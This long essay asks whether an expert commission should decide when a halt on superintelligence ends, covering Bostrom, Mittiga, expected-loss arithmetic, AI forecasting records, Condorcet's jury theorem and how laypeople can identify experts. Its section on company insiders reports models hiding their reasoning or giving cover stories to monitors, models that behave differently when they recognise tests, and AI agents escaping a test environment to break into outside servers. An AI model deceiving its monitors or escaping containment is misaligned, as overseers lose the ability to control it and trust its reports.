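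Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, and the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

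Bostrom names AI as one possible source of a black ball. He argues that general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing, probably with constant surveillance, and global governance strong enough to hold states to their agreements. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower could provide that governance by imposing a scheme on everyone else. Bostrom does not recommend any of this, but he counts the hypothesis as one reason in favour, to weigh against others, such as the danger that a pernicious ideology could capture a world government and end political progress.

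A critic of Bostrom objects, in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This matters less for AI, because companies racing each other could cause one without wanting to. A greater difficulty in using Bostrom to argue for expert rule is that the policing he has in mind suppresses acts nearly everyone condemns, so experts and the public are on the same side against a few offenders. But the commission's difficult decisions would come when many reasonable people thought the halt had gone on long enough.

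Anyone who defends expert rule by pointing to a danger needs to explain why the public cannot be left to judge that danger for itself. One reason is lack of time. International agreements can take decades to negotiate, but once a danger becomes obvious, there may be very little time left to deal with it. Bostrom notes that it could even become obvious only after that time has passed, if people can keep denying it until it is too late. With AI, the time to act might come when only specialists find the evidence convincing.

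Secrecy is another reason to let experts decide. In the story of the glass and the battery, the US government cannot explain why it is closing physics departments without telling everyone how to make a bomb. A full account of why some training method is dangerous might teach a rival to use it. If the public cannot see the reasons, somebody with access to them has to decide. But secrecy also makes it harder for others to find the experts' mistakes. Bostrom cites *The Progressive*, a magazine that published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few designated experts put subjects off limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

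Another argument for expert rule concerns irreversible errors. Democracies correct many of their mistakes because voters can replace the government, but they could not correct a mistake that killed the voters. Defenders of expert rule conclude that it is worth having the best judges make such decisions from the start, even if the public participates less. The same reasoning should make them wary of a permanent commission, since creating a body that nobody can dismiss is also a mistake that would be hard to undo.

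The political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, argues that a government's legitimacy has two parts. Foundational legitimacy is its ability to keep its people safe, now and in the future. Contingent legitimacy depends on whether it uses power in ways its people can accept, which today usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. In good times a government can have both. In an emergency they may conflict, and Mittiga argues that safety then comes first, because people must be alive to benefit from democracy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, liberal democracies postponed elections and restricted movement, often without losing their legitimacy.

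An AI settlement could borrow this argument. If racing to build superintelligence leaves a government unable to protect its citizens, a government that insists on a vote before stopping may be less legitimate than one that stops without a vote. But Mittiga accepts emergency measures only if they are necessary, have a reasonable chance of working, and go no further than the crisis requires. The Chilean government failed these tests in 2019. It sent militarised police against students protesting about a rise in metro fares, then declared martial law when much larger protests followed. Mittiga does not regard this as legitimate, because the government had created most of the danger itself and could have calmed the protests peacefully.

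In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) denies having advocated authoritarian rule. The paper is a reply to Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace, who hold that climate change is not an emergency because it is neither sudden nor temporary. Mittiga imagines an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century unless countries start work at once and continue for decades. That would surely be a slow emergency, and advanced AI might be one too. But in a slow emergency, emergency powers last a long time. The Roman Senate regularly reviewed whether a dictator should keep his powers, whereas the commission would decide for itself when its emergency was over.

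An emergency doesn't automatically put experts in charge either. For climate change, Mittiga would prefer citizens' assemblies with legal authority, ideally with members chosen by lot. Mittiga also sets aside whether people have a duty to obey a legitimate government, so the argument shows at most that coercion could be permissible, which is less than a right to command.

### What high stakes do to the sums

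A short calculation shows why the size of the danger matters so much to this case. Suppose that an expert body decides wrongly 10% of the time and a public process 20% of the time. (These figures are invented, and the forecasting record of AI experts is a separate matter.) A wrong decision costs L. Imposing the experts' decision on people who have not authorised it costs C, whether or not the decision is right. The expected losses are:

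- Experts impose their decision: 0.1 × L + C
- The public decides: 0.2 × L

Imposition has the lower expected loss when 0.1 × L is greater than C. L may well be too small in a dispute about tariffs, but in a decision about superintelligence it might be the death of everyone alive, about eight billion people. The experts' advantage would then save 800 million lives on average. If imposition were as bad as ten million deaths, that benefit would be eighty times C, and an advantage of only an eighth of a percentage point would be enough to break even. Counting future generations lowers the break-even point further. For any fixed, finite C, some value of L is large enough to outweigh it.

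Defenders think this is right. People accept quarantine for a deadly disease but not for a cold, and a principle that forbids overruling a vote even to save everyone's life seems absurd. Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that incompetent rule wrongs the people subject to it, so defenders could object to the injustice as well as the expected loss.

Critics reply that the argument would justify too much, because nothing in the formula is specific to AI or to experts. It would let any group very slightly more reliable than the public abolish elections, censor its opponents and do anything else that slightly reduced the chance of disaster. It also assumes that a large enough benefit can justify rule without consent. Somebody who accepts Estlund's acceptability requirement will say that a benefit does not give anyone the right to impose it, although even that person might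 allow coercion to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

The formula also favours experts less than it seems to, because it holds C fixed while L grows. If the wrong people could take over the expert body and keep control of it, part of C would be a permanent loss on the same scale as L. If C were 15% of L, for example, imposition would lose however high the stakes. Large stakes also magnify any difference in reliability, so if the experts were slightly less reliable than the public, perhaps because they shared a bias, the same large L would count just as heavily against them.

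People who reject a decision may evade it, build in secret or fight, and this resistance can change the result considerably. Let r be the share of correct expert decisions that fail because they meet more resistance than a public decision would. If a defeated decision is as bad as a wrong one, the experts' failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × r, while the public's stays at 0.2.

| Correct expert decisions defeated by resistance | Experts' failure rate | When imposition has the lower expected loss |
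|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | L is more than 10 times C |
| 5% | 14.5% | L is more than about 18 times C |
| 10% | 19% | L is more than 100 times C |
| 20% | 28% | Never |

The experts' advantage disappears when resistance defeats one correct decision in nine. Beyond that point, imposition is worse even if C is zero, and higher stakes widen the gap. Resistance can be considerable, as Liberia and Chile show. With AI, a government that never agreed to a halt has good reason to hide its data centres if it expects strikes on them. So even a defender of expert rule who cares only about preventing disaster has reason to seek people's agreement, at least while there is time to get it.

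### Who in AI safety holds this view

Few people in AI safety, if any, defend expert rule outright. Scher and colleagues, the AI Futures Project and Forethought all propose only delegation, in which governments either lend out a power they can take back or let others make one narrow finding. Some people in the field distrust majorities, partly because majorities have treated minorities badly, but this distrust doesn't commit them to expert rule.

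Bostrom comes closer to accepting a settlement imposed without consent. But the superpower in his example would need strength, and he does not say it would also need better judgement, so this is not really epistocracy. Jeffrey defends the authority of experts outright and lists "technological security" among the fields that expert institutions might handle, but she is a political philosopher, and her main examples are disasters, disease and the environment.

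Delegation is easier to distinguish from expert rule on paper than in practice. A government's right to overrule its experts matters only if it has the time and information to use it, and people who argue for expert decisions on the grounds of short deadlines and secrecy assume that it may have neither. MIRI's draft gives governments thirty days to consider an emergency change to the training limits. If they had three hours and could not see the evidence, they would probably just accept the change.

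## Whether AI experts judge these questions better

The calculations in favour of expert rule were based on the assumption that experts decide wrongly half as often as the public. Nobody has a record of decisions about when to end a halt on superintelligence, but people have forecast AI progress for long enough to compare experts' forecasts with everyone else's.

### The forecasting record

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks that anyone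 who expected the advances these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI had found to one such problem.

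The best running comparison of experts with other people comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, together with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers its survey from April and May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest software task, measured by the hours a human expert would need, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR measured a new model at 3.1 hours.

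By then the experts no longer expected the fastest progress. Their median date for an eight-hour task was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Neither 2028 nor 2030 has arrived, but Todd thinks that six hours by the end of 2026 is on track, which would make even the superforecasters' date look too late. Superforecasters had also changed their minds more. Over nine months, their average rating of how much AI will have changed society by 2040 rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

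Experts have a real advantage over the public in this field, but their advantage over skilled forecasters is doubtful. Even the first finding deserves some caution, because scores on mathematics, programming and revenue all rose together. That makes 18 months of results closer to one test than to a dozen, and any group that happened to expect fast progress would have done well. Few people would want the heads of AI companies to run the commission, even though they are the best judges by the same standard.

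Short-term forecasts look better. Epoch AI, a research group, checked forecasts of AI progress by the end of 2025. The median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was 62% and the result was 82%. An expert body could probably rely on forecasts like these if it reviewed its rules every year, but not if it had to predict in 2027 what AI would be able to do in 2040.

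### How far experts disagree about catastrophe

In the 1980s, according to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He wondered what the word "expert" could mean if that was possible. AI researchers disagree at least as much about catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of its probability from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the same line of work, yet Hinton's estimate is 10–20% and Bengio's is 20%, at least a thousand times LeCun's. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since "doom" may mean extinction or only a permanent loss of control, but differences in definition don't explain most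 of it.

Large surveys show a similar spread. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, so the results are a baseline rather than a measure of current opinion. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On one version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those answers with the views of an audience at Harvard, whose mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event about extinction, or to work on preventing it, are hardly typical.

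The wording of a question also strongly affects experts' answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

More recent surveys have often asked what researchers worry about or want. A team at University College London put the open question "What worries you most about AI?" to more than 4,000 of them. As Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports, only 3% named a threat to human existence, and another 4% named the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) came higher. Karanam presents this as a corrective to the headlines about extinction, but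 it doesn't contradict the earlier survey. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. (About four of the 3,718 people whose answers the team analysed worried most about the public's lack of say in how AI is governed.)

Researchers may have become more cautious since. In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) covered, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% favoured it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. The questions and samples differed, so the size of the change is uncertain. Individual warnings have also become more urgent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026)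 quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The sceptics may be less informed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. A defender of the commission could therefore argue that the experts who count are those who have studied the danger, and that they disagree less. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so familiarity may be as much a result of worry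 as a cause of it.

This disagreement matters more for ending a halt than for starting one. If a 1% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, a government can start one without finding out whether the right figure is 5% or 50%. Ending it is harder, because somebody has to judge that the danger has fallen far enough. MIRI suggested keeping its proposed restrictions until there was an established consensus that alignment methods would work on superintelligence. Experts whose risk estimates now range from near zero to near certainty may take a very long time to reach that consensus.

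### Capabilities, risk and politics

A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is weak evidence that someone would make the commission's other judgements well. People who forecast benchmark scores find out within a year or two how wrong they were, and can correct themselves. Todd, for example, made better forecasts after noticing a mistaken assumption that progress would slow to its earlier rate. People who estimate the chance of extinction can't learn from their errors in this way. Nobody would be left to check their estimates after an extinction, and if no catastrophe happens, someone who said 1% and someone who said 20% can both claim to have been right.

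The commission would also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are hard to score even in principle. If the commission keeps the halt in place because it expects disaster otherwise, nobody learns whether disaster would have followed. The commission could therefore be too cautious for decades without seeing any evidence of its mistake. If it were too bold, the first evidence might be a disaster that it could not reverse.

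Judging a halt also requires political knowledge, because whether it makes the world safer depends on whether governments comply, whether rivals build in secret, and how a country would respond to an attack on its data centres. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI. A commission could add diplomats, but specialists in foreign affairs are no more united. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 of them about AI in 2035. They disagreed on almost everything except that governance was failing, and more than 80% expected it to be fragmented. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that forecasts made by 284 political experts over about two decades were, on average, little better than chance and worse than simple statistical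 rules.

None of this shows that the public judges these questions better. A randomly chosen citizen probably knows less about AI than an AI researcher and less about diplomacy than a diplomat. But the knowledge premise requires a small group that is better at the whole decision, and the evidence for such a group covers only the most measurable part of that decision.

### Aristotle's feast and Landemore's diversity

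Even a panel of the best individuals available may do worse than a larger group that includes them. Aristotle made this argument, and Estlund illustrated it with a standardised test. In the *Politics*, Aristotle compares the many to people who each bring a dish to a feast, which can turn out better than a dinner that one person pays for. Different people also notice different parts of a play or a poem, and together they notice the whole. He adds that makers are not always the best judges of what they make. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges a dinner better than the cook. Likewise, patients waiting for a treatment know something about the harm of a halt that alignment researchers don't.

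Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who objects to AI plans that leave the public out, turned Aristotle's suggestion into a full defence of democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). Her main idea is cognitive diversity, or differences in how people picture a problem and look for solutions. She illustrates it with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury is about to convict a boy of stabbing his father. One juror, who grew up in a slum, knows how people hold a switchblade and sees that the wound doesn't fit. Another remembers marks on a witness's nose and realises that she wears glasses, which she would not have had on in bed. The jury would have got the case wrong without these two jurors, though neither is the cleverest person in the room.

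Landemore also relies on a theorem by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page, who proved that, under certain conditions, a team drawn at random from a large pool will do better than a team of the best individuals. People get stuck on a problem when their own method can't improve their solution any further. The best problem solvers often share a training, so they tend to get stuck on the same few solutions, and putting them in a team adds little. In a more varied team, somebody can usually improve on the solution where another person is stuck. Landemore concludes that, since nobody knows in advance which differences a political problem will call for, it is safest to include everyone, or a random sample if everyone is too many.

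The theorem's conditions are demanding. Everyone in the pool must be fairly good at the problem and must recognise a better solution when shown one. These conditions fit a jury better than an argument about neural networks, where most citizens could not tell a good technical proposal from a bad one without help. People must also agree on what makes a solution better, which they don't if some want to minimise the chance of extinction and others want cures soon. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the theorem is trivial and supports no lesson about real groups.

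Adding members can make a group worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting bots and ten professional human forecasters, in which a score of zero meant a tie. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. However, these teams only pooled separate forecasts, and Landemore's argument is largely about what people learn from discussion.

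The commission could answer much of Landemore's criticism by recruiting economists, engineers from several countries, historians of arms control and some of the sceptics, all of whom would still be experts. Her argument is therefore mainly an objection to a small panel of like-minded people. It also supports involving the general public in questions where ordinary experience is relevant, such as what people would lose under a halt and whether they would accept it.

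### The Condorcet jury theorem

A larger group can judge better even if its members never discuss the question. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance p of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, a majority is more reliable than a single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority's reliability falls towards zero as the group grows.

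Three people who are each right 70% of the time show how it works. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%. In either case the majority is right, so its reliability is 78.4%. For a group of any odd size n, the chance that exactly k members are right is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the reliability of the majority.

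If a commission of 11 independent experts decides by majority vote and each expert is right 70% of the time, the commission will be right about 92% of the time. A majority vote of 1,001 independent citizens who are each right only 55% of the time would be right more than 99.9% of the time, and about 200 such citizens would match the commission. A democrat can therefore accept that every expert is much better than every citizen and still trust the citizens' majority more, as long as the citizens are reliable enough and there are enough of them.

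The same arithmetic can defeat the case for democracy. If each citizen is right 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 is right less than 0.1% of the time. A drop of ten percentage points in individual accuracy is enough to make a majority that was almost always right almost always wrong. Caplan's survey is evidence that this can happen, since the public's mistakes about economics leaned in predictable directions. Most citizens would start with no knowledge of whether a given training method is safe, and a misleading advertising campaign could easily push their accuracy below one half.

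Independence is the weakest assumption for both groups. Citizens watch the same programmes and follow the same parties, and experts read the same papers and often trained with the same people. To see the effect, suppose that on some share of questions everyone in a group follows a single source, which is right as often as a typical member, and that members judge the other questions independently.

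| Share of questions on which the whole group follows one source | Majority of 11 experts is right | Majority of 1,001 citizens is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 99.9% |
| A quarter | 87% | 89% |
| Half | 81% | 77% |
| All | 70% | 55% |

The citizens' advantage disappears when both groups follow a single source on about a third of questions. Adding members doesn't help much beyond that point. If the share were one half, no number of experts could raise the commission's accuracy above 85%. But the two groups may differ in how often their members share errors. If the experts followed one source on half the questions and the citizens on only a quarter, the citizens would still be ahead, by 89% to 81%.

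Forecasts of AI progress contain a lot of shared error. If the 1,000 researchers who expected a solution in about 2054 had made independent mistakes around the truth, the early guesses would have cancelled the late ones. Instead, their median was off by nearly three decades. Experts, superforecasters and the public also gave almost the same forecast for the length of software tasks, so pooling the three groups would not have helped. Crowds are often more reliable in other fields. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, where crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But the forecasts showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, and a decision about superintelligence would also be highly consequential.

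The voting rule matters as well as the voters. Suppose the 11 independent experts vote on whether to end the halt. Under simple majority, they would end it about 8% of the time when ending it was unsafe and 92% of the time when it was safe. If ending it took nine votes, those figures would fall to below 0.1% and 31%. The stricter rule gives little protection against a shared error. If the whole commission followed one source on half of its decisions, it would still end an unsafe halt about 15% of the time, even under the nine-vote rule. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much worse a catastrophe is than a needless delay, which is not a matter of skill in predicting AI.

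### Dahl on the guardians of nuclear weapons

The political scientist Robert Dahl made a similar point about an earlier technology in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He took the word "guardianship" from Plato to describe rule by a minority who claim special knowledge of how to govern. He thought Americans had slipped into it without choosing to, by leaving decisions that might kill most of them to a small number of officials and strategists. The usual excuse was that the subject was too technical for anyone else.

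Dahl answered that technical knowledge does not settle the decision. A physicist knows what a warhead will do to a city, but it takes moral judgment to decide whether to threaten cities to deter an attack, whether to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional war is going badly, or how much risk of war to accept for an ally's freedom. Training in physics or strategy gives nobody special insight into these choices. Even the strategic part was less scientific than it looked, because it depended on guesses about how frightened governments would behave in a kind of war that nobody had fought. Specialists also tend to know one field deeply and to be amateurs in the others, so when a decision draws on many fields, no specialist is an expert in all of them.

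People who work in national security seem to recognise the difference between estimating a risk and accepting it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. That answer combines an estimate of the danger with a choice about how much to accept.

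The guardians' best reply is that nobody can neatly separate facts from values. A voter who accepts a "small" risk, believing it is one in a million when it is really one in 20, has not made the trade-off they think they have. The same people have to understand the facts and weigh the values, and it may be easier to teach a few experts to take everyone's interests seriously than to teach eight billion people how AI systems fail. Guardians can add that values differ less here than in most of politics. People argue about taxes, but nearly all of them want to stay alive, so most of the disagreement about a halt may be about the facts.

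This reply is persuasive when the risk is very high or very low. If everybody agreed that ending the halt carried a 50% chance of extinction, hardly anyone would want to end it, and if the chance were one in a trillion, hardly anyone would object. Between these extremes, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Suppose that resuming now carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting another year would cut this to 0.95%. With eight billion people now alive, waiting would save about four million lives on average. Suppose also that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, so that a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. Someone who counts only people now alive, and counts them equally, would end the halt. Someone who also counts future generations would keep it, and so might someone who thinks it worse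 to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them.

Guardians who wanted to make this choice for everyone would have to show that they weigh such considerations better than other people do, and even a long record of accurate forecasts would not show that.

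## How the right experts could be identified

Even if some people are better than others at judging when a halt on superintelligence can safely end, the governments that set up the commission would still have to find them. Few ministers know more about neural networks than their voters do. Plato raises this difficulty in his early dialogue the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

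### A layperson and two rival experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its modern form in *Experts* (2001). A layperson hears two apparent experts contradict each other and must decide which to believe. They have no opinions about the subject that they trust enough to use, and no time to become an expert. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. A good reputation doesn't guarantee that someone has either. A person can also know every paper in a field, and who holds which view, and still be wrong about the field's main question.

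The dispute over AI and extinction fits this description well, since even Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree sharply about it. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that might help a minister choose between two such people: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

Experts' arguments give a layperson limited help in choosing between them, because many of their claims are "esoteric", meaning that a layperson cannot check them. A minister can find out whether a company published a safety report, but not whether a training method makes deception less likely. Goldman thinks a minister can still learn from watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the minister can't judge the answers. But speed and polish are poor signs of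 knowledge, because they can be coached. The two sides in this dispute have also argued for years, so each has a reply to nearly every objection.

Counting experts is tempting, but Goldman shows that it can mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. The reasoning uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let H be the claim that resuming AI development now would be disastrous. When a researcher X endorses H, the minister should multiply the odds of H by

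P(X endorses H | H is true) ÷ P(X endorses H | H is false)

When a second researcher, Y, agrees, the minister should multiply again, by

P(Y endorses H | X does, and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H | X does, and H is false)

If Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong, this second ratio is one, and Y's agreement adds nothing. Suppose the minister starts at 50%, and X endorses H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. X's view alone raises the minister's probability to 80%. The effect of Y then depends on how Y came to agree (the figures are invented):

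| How Y forms an opinion | Y agrees if H is true | Y agrees if H is false | Minister's probability after hearing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows X blindly | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Usually follows X, right or wrong | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Checks X's reasons and catches some errors | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Works independently and is as reliable as X | 80% | 20% | 94% |

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady rejects the general principle behind this result and thinks Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. People choose whom to follow, and someone who chooses carefully gives others a reason to trust the person they chose. The formula can allow for that, since a careful follower is more likely to follow X when X is right. In practice, though, a minister who sees a thousand signatures on an open letter about extinction, or on a letter from sceptics, doesn't know which row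 of the table most of the signatories belong in.

Credentials have a similar weakness, because people already in the field award them, mostly to those who have mastered its accepted methods and beliefs. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had impressive qualifications but doubtful expertise. Credentials also don't separate the two sides in this dispute, since Bengio and LeCun share a Turing Award.

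Interests are easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A minister should therefore discount a company head's claim that the company's models are safe. But a safety researcher's career also depends partly on people continuing to see a danger, and a minister who discounts everyone with something at stake will have few experts left.

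### Track records when the event can happen only once

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. His example is a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can tell today whether the prediction is true, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson can infer that this person has relevant knowledge, without learning any astronomy. Luck is unlikely to explain a success when there were many possible answers, as there were when engineers worked out how to land on the moon.

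Extinction differs on both counts. It either happens or it doesn't, and nobody could check the forecasts if it did. Even if humanity survived, a minister would learn little about which forecasters to trust. Suppose that one forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2040, another gives 1%, and a minister thinks each equally likely to be right. If everyone is alive in 2040, the minister's confidence in the optimist should rise only from 50% to 55%, because even the pessimist thought survival likely. If the two had instead given those probabilities for each of 20 unrelated accidents and none had happened, the minister's confidence in the optimist would have risen to about 99%.

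A minister could instead look at what people predicted about AI systems before the systems existed. Someone who expected in 2020 that models would learn to recognise safety tests and behave differently during them deserves some credit. Such successes show that a researcher understands current models. But to rely on that researcher's forecasts about extinction, the minister must assume that the same understanding will hold for systems far more capable than any the researcher has studied, and the experts disagree about whether it will.

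### What company insiders know

Employees of the companies that build the most powerful AI systems see them first. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. According to these sources, the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or produced cover stories for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think this can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

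These may well be the best-informed people in the world on the subject, but a minister could do little with their warning. They are anonymous, so nobody outside can look up their credentials or past predictions. Colleagues have seen the same tests and discussed them with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among two dozen independent witnesses. It still counts for something that the same worry arose at two rival companies, and that the people raising it seem to be speaking against their own financial interest, since AI companies make money by releasing models.

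Outsiders can check how capable the models are more easily than how controllable they are. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Anyone with enough computing power can verify the proof, but outsiders can't verify whether Anthropic can contain the model that helped to find it. The companies' replies don't show whether they can control their models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company.

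Insiders also depend on the companies they assess. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of breaking clear policies on sensitive information and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

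In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone else must guess what is allowed. The public evidence does not show whose account is right, but even if OpenAI's is, the case shows how much power an employer has over this kind of expert. Employees who fear for their jobs may keep quiet whether or not they are worried about a model, so their silence is not evidence that it is safe. Dismissed researchers also lose access to unreleased models, and their knowledge of them soon goes out of date. A commission that wanted independent experts would need its own right to test those models.

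### Doubts about political expertise

The commission would also need people who can predict how governments and markets will behave. Some philosophers doubt that such experts exist. Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, argues against Brennan that there is no superior political judgement and no uncontroversial social science. Brennan compares good political judgement to the skill of pilots, plumbers and surgeons. Reiss replies that pilots and passengers want the same thing and pilots know how to achieve it, whereas in politics people have conflicting goals, the goals are vague until someone decides how to measure them, and it is often unclear which policies would achieve them.

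Brennan cites free trade as an example of something economists agree on. Reiss answers that at best mainstream economists agree on it. Ha-Joon Chang, an economist outside the mainstream, argues that nearly all of today's rich countries grew rich through protectionism and subsidies. So whether a layperson finds a consensus depends on whom they count as an economist, and Reiss thinks any standard for deciding this depends on theoretical and political convictions. A minister could likewise find one consensus among people who work on extinction risk from AI and another among people who work on its present harms, such as biased algorithms, because the two groups often read different papers and doubt each other's priorities.

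Reiss also relies on Tetlock's finding that political experts forecast little better than chance, and adds that those with the biggest media profiles did especially badly. These are presumably also the experts a minister has heard of. Brennan objects that the novices in Tetlock's study were students at Berkeley, an elite university, and that the questions were hard. Reiss responds that comparing experts with clever students is a good way to test whether specialist knowledge adds anything to general ability, and that in the study it didn't. Almost all the questions the commission would face would also be hard.

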